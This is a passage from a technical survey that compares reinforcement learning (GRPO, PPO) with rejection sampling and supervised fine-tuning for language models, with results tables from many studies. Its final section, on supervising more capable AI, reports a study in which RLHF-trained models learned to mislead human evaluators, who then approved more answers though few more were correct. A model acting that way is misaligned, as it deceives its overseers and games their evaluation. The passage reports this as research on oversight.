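A single round is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and repeated rounds are called expert iteration. When step 3 keeps the best of $n$ responses, the method is also called best-of-n distillation, because the model learns to produce in one attempt what used to take $n$ attempts.

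These methods are useful as ablations. Like reinforcement learning, they train on text the model wrote and score whole responses with the same reward model or verifier. But they never directly lower the probability of a bad response, and they may make hundreds of updates before sampling again. If they match reinforcement learning, the scorer and the model's own text are enough to explain most of its advantage over SFT on demonstrations. If they fall short, the difference can't be due to a better scorer, because both use the same one.

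### How good the best of n can be

Take $n+1$ responses from the same model, and set one aside at random. The best of the other $n$ beats it unless the one set aside happens to be the best of all, which has a probability of $1/(n+1)$. If there are no ties, best-of-n sampling therefore beats the original model at a rate of

$$\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

The KL divergence from the original model follows from ranking responses. Let $u$ be the share of the model's responses that a given response beats. For a random response, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, its density is $nu^{n-1}$, so

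$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Samples per prompt | Win rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 nats |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formulas for KL divergence and win rate are only upper bounds, though many papers had treated the KL formula as exact. Both are accurate when the model rarely repeats itself, but can be far too high when samples repeat or tie. For example, if a model gives one right answer and one wrong answer, each half the time, best-of-$n$ sampling can never exceed a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the model or a win rate of 75% against it, however large $n$ is.

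Ties are normal in mathematics, where a verifier marks answers only as right or wrong. Keeping only correct answers from a model that is right with probability $p$ gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/p)$.

The win rates also depend on the same scorer picking the best sample and judging the comparison. In WebGPT, the best of 64 answers should have beaten a single answer about 98% of the time according to the reward model, but human raters preferred it only 68% of the time.

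Repeating the process takes far fewer samples than increasing $n$. The best of four responses, each of which is already the best of four, is the best of 16. Two rounds of best-of-4 distillation could therefore match best-of-16 with 8 samples per prompt, and five rounds could match best-of-1,024 with 20. In practice, the model won't imitate the best responses perfectly in each round, and any mistakes in the reward model accumulate.

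### A short history

The name expert iteration comes from a 2017 paper by Anthony and colleagues. *STaR* (2022) applied a similar loop to reasoning in language models. The model tried to solve each problem step by step. When it failed, it was given the correct answer and tried to write reasoning that led to it. The model then trained on the solutions from either attempt that reached the correct answer. This works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start, and GPT-2 was too weak to improve this way even at arithmetic. When guessing often gives the right answer, as with yes-or-no questions, the model also trains on a lot of bad reasoning.

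STaR samples one solution per problem and restarts from the original pretrained model in every round. RAFT (Dong et al., 2023) samples several responses and continues training the current model. ReST, also from 2023, likewise alternates between sampling from the current policy and training on the samples. Meta's Llama 2 team used rejection sampling for its earlier chat models and added PPO later.

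*Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared expert iteration with PPO, drawing 96 samples per training question. According to *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024), expert iteration did about as well as PPO or better.

*BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) shows that, apart from ties, best-of-$n$ sampling gives the optimal RLHF policy for the reward $\log u$ with a KL penalty of $\beta=1/(n-1)$. Here $u$ is the response's percentile rank among the model's own samples, written as a fraction. Moving a response from the 1st percentile to the 50th raises this reward by 3.9, while moving it from the 50th to the top raises it by only 0.7. So although the model trains only on the best samples, the distribution it is meant to learn has very few bad responses. With $n=4$, a response from the worst tenth is selected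 once in 10,000 attempts.

A model can approach this distribution by minimizing forward KL, which is the same as SFT on the winners, or reverse KL, which leads to a policy gradient. Sessa and colleagues compared the two on news summaries with $n=8$. The SFT version got clearly lower reward, while an equal mix of the two losses did about as well as the policy gradient alone. All three versions had the same target and scorer, so some of reinforcement learning's advantage here came from how it trained the model. But the policy gradient also used fresh samples and lowered the probability of below-average ones, and the experiment doesn't identify which of these differences helped.

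### When imitating correct answers is nearly enough

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found a much smaller gap. They trained two models on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. In each iteration, the model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 problems. RAFT trained only on the correct answers. RAFT++ added PPO's clipping rule and a correction for the policy having changed since it wrote the samples. REINFORCE gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1, without a baseline. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks:

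| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ achieved 99% of GRPO's gain on Qwen and 95% on Llama, without using any wrong answers. The Qwen result alone would be weak evidence, since Qwen can improve greatly even with random rewards, but the Llama result was similar. RAFT++ drew new samples in every iteration, so these results provide little evidence about training on older samples.

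RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed and fell behind. Its answers had become much less varied, which left it fewer new solutions to learn from. When Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit in training Llama, the answers stayed more varied and RAFT++ improved later in training. This fits the earlier evidence that penalizing wrong answers helps mainly by keeping alternative answers available.

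Xiong and colleagues also asked why GRPO beat REINFORCE. If all four answers to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE penalizes them all, although it has no better answer to move toward. GRPO ignores the problem, because every answer's reward equals the group's average. Removing such problems from REINFORCE's training data produced most of the improvement, while removing problems with only correct answers did little. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage over REINFORCE is that it implicitly filters out problems with no correct answers. RAFT has the same advantage, because it trains only on correct answers.

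The filter may not be the whole explanation. Subtracting the group's average reward should also cancel the updates from problems with only wrong answers, but in their experiments, doing so didn't increase the reward REINFORCE achieved.

### Does reinforcement learning just choose better prompts?

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that the filter also explains why reinforcement learning generalizes better than SFT. With eight samples per prompt, GRPO learns from a prompt only if some samples are right and others are wrong. If the model is right with probability $p$, the chance of this is

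$$1-p^8-(1-p)^8,$$

which is 99% when $p$ is 50%, 34% when it is 5% or 95%, and 8% when it is 1%. GRPO therefore spends most of its training on prompts of medium difficulty, while SFT learns from every example, including those far beyond the model's ability.

Lu and colleagues tested this on models that process images, without using reinforcement learning at first. They sorted training examples by how many of eight sampled answers were right, then ran SFT on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard ones, using the correct labels. They tested the models on photographs like those in training and on ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of object in paintings, cartoons and other art. The table gives the change in accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

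| Training examples | Similar photographs | Artistic images |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (all eight answers right) | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Medium | +7.3 | +1.4 |
| Hard (all eight answers wrong) | +7.1 | −14.1 |

The model learned as much about photographs from hard examples as from medium ones, but the hard examples made it much worse elsewhere. They also produced the largest gradients, so a few could strongly affect training. Hard examples made up 13.5% of the full training set. When they made up 5% of the data, accuracy on the artistic images was 3.7 points lower than with none.

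Removing the hard examples was enough for SFT to beat GRPO. On four tests with unfamiliar images or descriptions, ordinary SFT averaged 57.6%, GRPO 59.5%, SFT on medium examples 60.4%, and SFT on easy and medium examples 61.1%. (The paper gives the last figure as 62.1%, but its four scores average 61.1%.)

This is good evidence that hard examples can make SFT generalize badly. It is less relevant to the difference between reinforcement learning and rejection sampling, because rejection sampling never trains on an answer the model couldn't produce. If the filter were the main cause of reinforcement learning's advantage, imitating the model's own correct answers should work about as well as GRPO.

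In a further experiment, on visual reasoning, rejection sampling did about as well as GRPO. Across six benchmarks, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 47.6% with rejection sampling and 48.1% with GRPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.2% and 53.1%. But ordinary SFT on a stronger model's solutions beat both methods at both sizes, so this experiment can't show why reinforcement learning would beat SFT.

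### GRPO against rejection sampling on the same prompts

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested the filtering hypothesis directly and got a very different result. The task was to filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then report a value such as the count or median of the numbers left. A program generated the problems and computed the answers. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and training changed only a small set of added parameters.

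The training prompts came in three sets. The easy set contained 100 problems that the model usually solved, and the mixed set contained 100 problems split about equally between easy, medium and hard. The curated set contained the 73 problems from the mixed set that the model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts, the ones GRPO could learn from.

In each GRPO run, the model generated 19,200 answers, with new samples at each of the 300 steps. For rejection sampling, the original model wrote 192 answers to each prompt before training, which also comes to 19,200 for 100 prompts. Chaudhry then fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. To avoid comparing GRPO with a weak baseline, Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for rejection sampling on each prompt set, but used a single published recipe for GRPO. Each main result is an average over three runs.

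In September 2026, before any training, Chaudhry registered hypotheses, predictions and a rule for what would count as an effect. A difference had to be more than twice the variation between runs on 300 test problems and have the same sign on 200 harder ones. Chaudhry predicted that curated prompts would let rejection sampling recover most of GRPO's lead.

In the table, the first column of results takes the model's most likely token at each step, the second averages over eight random samples per problem, and the third is pass@64 on 100 of the problems:

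| Training | Most likely answer | Random samples | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection sampling, easy | 65.9% | 53.5% | 94.0% |
| Rejection sampling, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 96.3% |
| Rejection sampling, curated | 66.9% | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Three rounds of rejection sampling, curated | 70.1% | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3% | 70.1% | 95.7% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 96.3% |
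| GRPO, curated | 77.8% | 76.3% | 96.7% |
| GRPO, format-only reward | 63.7% | 60.3% | 94.0% |
| GRPO, random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 91.0% |

GRPO led by 8.4 points on the easy prompts, 9.2 on the mixed ones and 10.9 on the curated ones. Chaudhry preregistered only the curated comparison, where GRPO had more samples (19,200 against 14,016). The other two used equal numbers, but Chaudhry added them after seeing the test results. Since the leads are similar, the extra samples probably don't explain much of the 10.9 points.

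The prediction about curated prompts was wrong. Training on them with rejection sampling scored 2.7 points lower than training on the full mixed set, a difference that could be noise. Curation made little difference to GRPO either, as we would expect if uninformative prompts already have no effect on it. By the end of GRPO training on the mixed set, 61–70% of groups had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

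This counts against prompt filtering as the reason GRPO beats rejection sampling, but not against Lu and colleagues' explanation of why it beats SFT on correct labels. That is because rejection sampling had already excluded the answers most likely to do harm, those the model would never have written. Lu and colleagues also got their best results by keeping both easy and medium examples, a combination Chaudhry did not test separately.

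The two controls, each run once, used the mixed prompts and GRPO's usual settings. Random rewards made the model much worse, so the feedback's content clearly mattered. The other control rewarded any finished answer in the right format. It lowered the accuracy of the model's most likely answer but raised accuracy on random samples from 42.5% to 60.3%. Rejection sampling achieved less than that in every run, so its improvement on random samples may have come entirely from better formatting.

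GRPO didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve in 64 attempts, so its gain was mostly sharpening. It made the model more reliable on hard problems, where accuracy rose from 29.0% to 58.0% after training on the mixed set. No run that used rejection sampling on the original model's answers got above 29.7%.

Chaudhry then tried three rounds of rejection sampling on the curated prompts, with 64 new answers per prompt in each round after the first. This recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. The estimate is uncertain because the three-round run also trained for longer and on more answers, and re-evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from training on wrong answers, a higher learning rate, more samples, or sampling in 300 rounds instead of three.

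GRPO training also produced longer answers, and any answer cut off at the length limit counted as wrong. GRPO still led by at least 6 points on the test problems when Chaudhry counted every cut-off answer from rejection sampling as correct and every one from GRPO as wrong. On the harder problems, too many GRPO answers were cut off for a reliable comparison.

Chaudhry limits the conclusion to this task, model and recipe. Rejection sampling barely improved the model's most likely answers, so the gap between the methods is about as large as GRPO's whole gain. A better version of rejection sampling might narrow the gap.

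### Filtered samples from a reinforcement learning run

In *No Labels, No Problem*, Marsili and Gkioxari (2025) ran SFT on samples from their reinforcement learning run. Their system, VALOR, answers questions about images by writing a plan and a short program that calls tools such as an object detector. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 800 questions without answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked the plan's logic and whether the program followed it, among other things, and the total reward ranged from 0 to 1.

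For the SFT run, they collected outputs from VALOR's training with a reward of at least 0.7 and fine-tuned the original Qwen model on them. All three models in the table used the same improved object detector:

| Training | Omni3D-Bench | RoboSpatial | CountBenchQA | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.9% | 66.7% | 74.1% | 61.3% |
| SFT on filtered samples | 38.3% | 64.5% | 74.5% | 59.9% |
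| GRPO | 44.0% | 69.5% | 75.9% | 63.4% |

SFT gave almost none of GRPO's benefit and on average made the model slightly worse. GRPO's largest lead over SFT, 7.4 points, was on VSR, where the model judges whether statements about the positions of two objects are true. On Omni3D-Bench, which requires reasoning about distances and sizes, GRPO led by 5.7 points, but that test had only 100 questions.

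Old samples are probably not the main cause, because the SFT data came from the policy as it improved. The threshold may have been too low. The logic check was worth 0.3 of the reward, so a program could fail it, pass every other check and still reach 0.7. SFT would train the model to imitate that program as closely as a perfect one, whereas GRPO would push the model away from it if the other programs in its group scored higher.

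### Why the results differ

The table compares studies that trained one model with GRPO and another only on its own accepted answers. The leads are in percentage points on different benchmarks, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Study | Training prompts | Samples for SFT | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, Qwen | About 860,000 | New in every iteration | 0.2 |
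| Xiong and colleagues, Llama | About 860,000 | New in every iteration | 0.8 |
| Lu and colleagues, 7B model | 6,400 | The model's own correct answers | −0.1 |
| Marsili and Gkioxari, Omni3D-Bench | 800 | Saved from the GRPO run | 5.7 |
| Chaudhry, three rounds | 73 | New in each round | 7.7 |
| Chaudhry, one round | 73 | All from the original model | 10.9 |

GRPO's lead was small when SFT had thousands of prompts and large when it had hundreds or fewer. Xiong and colleagues had enough problems to train for about 840 iterations, at 1,024 problems per iteration, without repeating one. On Chaudhry's mixed set, rejection sampling used an average of about 84 correct answers per usable prompt and trained on each answer four times. A model can learn a lot about those particular problems this way without getting better at new ones. GRPO also reused the same prompts, but its answers changed as the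 policy changed.

Refreshing the samples more often also seems to help. Chaudhry's three rounds did better than one, and Zhao and colleagues' method for shortening reasoning worked much less well with older samples. But *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports matching or beating reinforcement learning on mathematics with samples from the original model. Its method contrasts good and bad answers, and changes the model only at tokens where it was uncertain. So old samples may be good enough in mathematics if the training method uses them well.

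Fresh samples aren't always enough. In Samineni and colleagues' Countdown experiment, training only on the current model's correct answers did much worse than training that also penalized wrong ones. So Xiong and colleagues' result doesn't mean that wrong answers are generally unimportant.

The balance of easy and hard examples may explain much of Chaudhry's gap. Rejection sampling keeps every correct answer, so 192 attempts yield about 173 training examples from a prompt the model solves 90% of the time, but only about 10 from one it solves 5% of the time. Hard problems made up a third of the problems in the mixed set but supplied only 595 of its 7,961 training examples.

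GRPO's weights compensate for this. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it gets a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, each gets 0.38, for the same total. The hard prompt therefore pushes the model toward correct answers as strongly as the easy one does, whereas under rejection sampling it would have a seventh of the influence. GRPO's gains were largest on hard problems, as we would expect from this weighting.

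Rejection sampling could do something similar by keeping the same number of correct answers to each prompt. Chaudhry suggests both this and sampling from the current model at every step, but lacked the compute to test either. Adding the two changes one at a time would show how much of GRPO's lead could still be due to its use of wrong answers.

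## How much each cause contributes

Some of the causes interact, so there is no single answer to what percentage of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from each.

### Shares depend on the order

Suppose a model gets these scores under four training methods. The numbers are invented:

| | Off-policy samples | On-policy samples |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers only | 60 | 64 |
| Good and bad answers | 65 | 75 |

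On-policy sampling alone adds 4 points to the simplest method, and using bad answers alone adds 5. Together they add 15 points, which is 6 more than the 9 points from adding their separate gains. Those 6 points appear only when a method has both components, so whichever component is added second appears to contribute more. On-policy sampling adds 10 points to a method that already uses bad answers, and using bad answers adds 11 to a method that already samples on-policy. These two figures add up to 21 rather than 15 because both include the same 6 points.

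One solution is to average each cause's contribution over the possible orders, which game theorists call the Shapley value. On-policy sampling then gets 7 points and bad answers get 8, for the correct total of 15. But this splits the 6 shared points equally, and nothing about the model justifies an equal split. A developer also needs to know the effect of a particular change, which the average doesn't give. Adding on-policy sampling to the simplest method would gain 4 points, and dropping it from the full method would lose 10.

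Averaging also requires a score for every combination of causes, which would be impractical for the eight differences between SFT and RLHF in the original studies. Most ablations start with the full method and remove one component at a time, so they measure only what each component adds when all the others are already present.

### Four combinations in one experiment

*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained code verifiers with and without on-policy sampling and with and without bad answers, in all four combinations. Each verifier reads two to five programs and picks the only one that is fully correct, without running any of them. The verifiers started from versions of Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and every method used the same number of updates.

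SFT and DPO used a fixed set of samples, while RAFT and GRPO used fresh ones. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets, where guessing would score 32.08%:

| Training | On-policy | Bad answers | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | No | No | 18.70% | 39.87% | 58.60% |
| DPO | No | Yes | 21.11% | 55.88% | 73.89% |
| RAFT | Yes | No | 32.30% | 52.72% | 67.20% |
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | 44.38% | 65.05% | 80.54% |

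From these scores we can calculate what each component was worth in either order, in percentage points:

| | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy sampling, added first | 13.6 | 12.9 | 8.6 |
| On-policy sampling, added last | 23.3 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Bad answers, added first | 2.4 | 16.0 | 15.3 |
| Bad answers, added last | 12.1 | 12.3 | 13.3 |

At 1.5 billion parameters, each component added more when the other was already present, as in the invented example, but in the larger models each added less when the other was present. Averaged over the two orders of adding them, on-policy sampling accounts for 72% of the gain at 1.5 billion parameters, 44% at 7 billion and 35% at 14 billion. Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that on-policy training matters most for small models. At 14 billion parameters, DPO used about a fifth as much compute per step as GRPO and scored within 7 points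 of it.

The smallest model's result probably depends more on whether it finished its answers than on how well it chose. The 1.5-billion-parameter DPO model gave a readable verdict only 43% of the time, and anything else counted as wrong. When it did give a verdict, it was right about 49% of the time, compared with about 45% for GRPO, though DPO may have finished mainly on the easier questions. The drop in the benefit of on-policy sampling from 23.3 points to 9.2 is therefore weak evidence that larger models need fresh samples less. The further drop to 6.7 is small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds.

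How much bad answers help depends on which version of RAFT, the method that leaves them out, is the baseline. When RAFT trained the largest model on every correct answer, the model scored only 51.2%, because easy problems supplied most of the examples. Limiting RAFT to five correct answers per problem raised the score to 67.2%, the figure in the table. Training on bad answers as well adds 13 points over the better version and 29 over the worse one.

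The experiment also tested long reasoning before the verdict. GRPO without it scored 9 points lower at 1.5 billion parameters, 15 at 7 billion and 26 at 14 billion. But the models without long reasoning started from a different version of Qwen and had a quarter of the token limit. With equal token limits, the gap at 14 billion parameters was only 8 points.

These shares apply to one task, with a program as the judge and the models' own answers as the SFT data. They may not even apply to other models of the same size. On a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, RAFT slightly outperformed DPO, whereas DPO did better on the Qwen model.

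### When demonstrations leave little to gain

Reinforcement learning can add almost nothing if the demonstrations are good enough. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to diagnose faults in AI training runs. A program generated the problems along with their correct answers, and another program graded the model's answers, with partial credit. For SFT, the model imitated 1,200 of the correct answers. The table gives average scores out of 100:

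| Training | Hard problems | Unfamiliar variants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

After a pilot showed how well SFT worked, Sagtani and Garg preregistered a test of what GRPO adds to it on two types of problem. On the hard set, which resembled the training data, GRPO produced no detectable gain (0.22 points, 95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On unfamiliar variants, it produced a very small gain (0.33 points, 95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.68).

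SFT had already captured about three quarters of the possible improvement, which is unsurprising because the demonstrations were perfect and came from the same generator as the test problems. But the model could still have gained 17 points on the hard problems, and GRPO gained almost none of those points.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that this is because the remaining mistakes were consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems that the SFT model hadn't fully solved, its three sampled answers all got the same score. GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that all score the same. The explanation is plausible, but they measured consistency on test problems, not on the groups used in training.

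The GRPO runs were also short, at 60 steps with a low learning rate, and the study covers one model and one run of each method. By contrast, reinforcement learning greatly improved the AceReason team's model even after far more SFT. So reinforcement learning can add almost nothing or a great deal after SFT, depending on what the model still has to learn and whether its samples are varied enough to learn it from.

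### Does SFT memorize while reinforcement learning generalizes?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) is the source of a common claim that reinforcement learning's main advantage appears on unfamiliar problems. It used two tasks with rules that could be changed. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in the training prompts, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test prompts. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right" in the test.

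Chu and colleagues took an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had some SFT, then gave it either more SFT or reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation. The table gives accuracy under the changed rules:

| Task | Start | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
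| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

In every row, SFT lost more than reinforcement learning gained, so most of the gap comes from whatever made SFT harmful. Part of reinforcement learning's gain also depended on the model being able to revise its answer after feedback from the verifier, which it couldn't do in SFT. In the text card game, reinforcement learning gained 6.0 points when the model had ten attempts, but only 0.5 when it had one.

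Several replies argue that SFT did badly because of its data or because it went on too long. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, point out that the rules never changed during SFT, so the model had no reason to read them. They tested this with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A Qwen model trained to answer with words such as "up" or "left" never succeeded when the prompt asked for numbers instead. When they scored its answers to that same prompt by the old rule, it succeeded 93% of the time, which showed that it had learned to solve the puzzle but ignore the instructions.

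Replacing the action names with random words in each training example raised success with numbers from 0 to 89%. Varied prompts weren't enough for the card game, though, where the new rules also introduced numbers the model hadn't trained on. These are the Qwen model's results when jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 7% |
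| SFT on step-by-step solutions | 86% |
| SFT on step-by-step solutions, varied prompts | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 80% |

SFT can therefore generalize very well on this task, but the step-by-step solutions came from a model that Lin and colleagues had trained on the same task with reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning baseline may also have been weak, since a Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, compared with 99% for their best SFT recipe.

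*RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy under the changed rules rose early in SFT and then fell, even while accuracy under the training rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning restored much of the lost accuracy but rarely raised it above the early peak. It worked only when it started from checkpoints with about 40–80% accuracy under the training rules, which fits Chu and colleagues' finding that it couldn't rescue a model after too much SFT.

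The pattern was similar when Jin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on other subjects:

| Checkpoint | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Best SFT checkpoint for other subjects | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| End of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| After reinforcement learning | 62.9 | 54.6 |

The early SFT checkpoint scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning on other subjects, but 3 points lower in mathematics. A developer would also need to test on other subjects to find that checkpoint, since the training loss doesn't show which one it is. Stopping early can also be a mistake. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes SFT on long reasoning where performance on other subjects first drops, then recovers with more training.

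The amount of data may also matter. In a typical comparison, SFT gets one answer per problem, while reinforcement learning gets eight or more. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and SFT on one correct answer per problem raised it less. SFT nearly caught up when it used as many correct answers as reinforcement learning had produced, about 40,000.

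Supervised fine-tuning caught up completely with reinforcement learning when Hou and colleagues added about 98,000 wrong answers, which the model imitated just like the correct ones. The researchers suggest that wrong answers still contain useful steps. So an experiment that removes wrong answers may remove useful examples as well as penalties.

In the best dataset, 90% of the answers came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger Qwen model. SFT on this mixture beat reinforcement learning. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B, SFT on the best mixture scored 42.6, reinforcement learning scored 42.5, and SFT on only the larger model's answers scored 39.7.

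These replies refute the claim that the SFT loss inevitably makes a model memorize. They don't show that SFT could have replaced reinforcement learning, because Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues both got their best SFT data from models trained with reinforcement learning. That training may be needed to find good answers even if SFT is enough to teach them to another model. Comparing only the final models credits SFT with both finding the answers and teaching them.

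### What the main ablations leave mixed

The table lists the main experiments meant to isolate a cause. "Still mixed" means the experiment can't separate the listed causes from one another.

| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Still mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (books) | Labelers, number of labels | All demonstrations, or half comparisons with reinforcement learning | Judging, reward model, fresh samples, bad answers |
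| Sharma and colleagues | Prompts, base model, critic | Strength of the SFT teacher | Strength of the critic, pairing of answers |
| Tang, Guo and colleagues | Responses, labels, loss | Order of the pairs | Freshness, other effects of order |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Teacher | Who wrote the prefixes | Familiar prefixes, amount of new text |
| Swamy and colleagues | Human comparisons, loss | Human-labeled pairs, or new pairs ranked by a reward model | Reward model, the model's own text, clearer pairs |
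| Kazemnejad and colleagues | Reward for the final answer, PPO | How PPO estimates credit | Finer credit, extra calls to the verifier |
| Zhu, Xia and colleagues | Problems, verifier | Correct samples, wrong samples or both | Knowing which answers are wrong, gains possible with random rewards |
| Xiong and colleagues | Problems, verifier, fresh samples | Correct samples only, or GRPO | Bad answers, weighting of problems |
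| Chaudhry | Problems, verifier | Rejection sampling, or GRPO | Fresh samples, bad answers, weighting of problems, learning rate |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues | Task, verifier, number of updates | On-policy sampling and bad answers | Differences between the losses |
| Hou and colleagues | Problems, number of answers | Reinforcement learning, or SFT on saved answers | Learning from answers, finding them |

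We can't add up the results in this table to explain the original 73.4% win rate for InstructGPT, because the studies used different tasks, models and starting points. The experiments that best isolate a single cause use programs or AI models as judges. Only the book study had the same people write demonstrations and compare outputs, and it doesn't separate four of the causes from one another.

### An experiment that would measure the raters' share

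To find out how much comes from people judging better than they write, an experimenter would need to change the type of label without changing anything else. One design would be:

1. Have each person spend half their time writing responses and half comparing pairs of model responses. Divide the prompts so that every prompt gets both kinds of label, but from different people.
2. Turn each demonstration into a comparison by pairing it with a model response to the same prompt and counting the demonstration as the winner.
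3. Fit one reward model to the demonstrations and another, of the same size, to the comparisons.
4. Use each reward model to rank responses for DPO. In one run, the starting model writes all the responses in advance. In another, the current model keeps writing new ones.

This gives four runs with the same loss, the same number of updates and the same use of bad answers:

| | Samples from the starting model | Samples from the current model |
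|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Comparisons | Run 3 | Run 4 |

Run 3 minus run 1 gives the value of comparisons without fresh samples, and run 4 minus run 2 gives their value with fresh samples. If the second difference is larger, comparisons and fresh samples reinforce each other, and no single percentage describes the raters' share of the gain. A useful fifth run would be ordinary SFT on the same demonstrations, because its gap from run 1 would show how much the reward model, bad answers and whole-response scoring together add when people only write demonstrations and don't compare answers.

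The experimenter should repeat the runs with equal numbers of labels as well as equal time, to rule out speed as the explanation. The first reward model might learn to recognize human writing instead of good writing, which would make demonstrations look less useful than they are. Rewriting the demonstrations in the model's style would reduce this problem, provided it didn't also change their quality.

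Even a clear win for comparisons wouldn't prove that people can recognize answers better than their own, since rejecting worse answers also helps. Researchers could test whether this ability matters by having raters write their own answers to some of the prompts after comparing the model's. Experts with more time would then identify the pairs in which both model answers were better than the rater's. If removing those pairs from training hurt the model more than removing the same number of other pairs, the raters' ability to judge answers that were better than their own would have helped.

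None of the studies in the table fills all four cells with labels from the same people. The book study comes closest, but it changed the type of label and the source of the samples at the same time. Labeling time is probably not the main obstacle. At the book study's labeling speeds, collecting 10,000 demonstrations and spending an equal amount of time on comparisons would take about 2,170 hours in total, less than half the time WebGPT's labels took.

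## What the explanations imply for supervising more capable AI

One hopeful argument about supervising AI starts from RLHF's success:

1. Models trained with RLHF outperform models trained to imitate people.
2. They do so because people judge answers better than they write them.
3. People can therefore supervise AI systems that outperform them, by judging the systems' work.

The rival explanations challenge the second step. If RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning because of fresh samples, cheap labels or a reward model that generalized well, it could have done so even with raters who judged no better than they wrote. Its success would then be poor evidence about whether people can supervise systems that do better work than they do. The conclusion could still be true, but it would need other support.

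Even if the second step is right, the third doesn't follow. Suppose a person writes essays that deserve 5 out of 10 but can reliably rank essays up to about 7. Training on that person's rankings could take a model from 5 to 7, so RLHF would beat imitating the person's essays. Beyond 7, the rankings would be guesses. The early RLHF studies show at most that raters could judge Reddit summaries and responses to everyday requests that were better than their own. They don't show how much better.

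### If the cause was raters' judgment

If raters' judgment produced most of the gain, the gain should shrink as answers get harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on tests they wrote.

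Both models were trained with SFT and then PPO. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest official tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

After PPO, evaluators approved more answers, but the share of correct answers barely rose:

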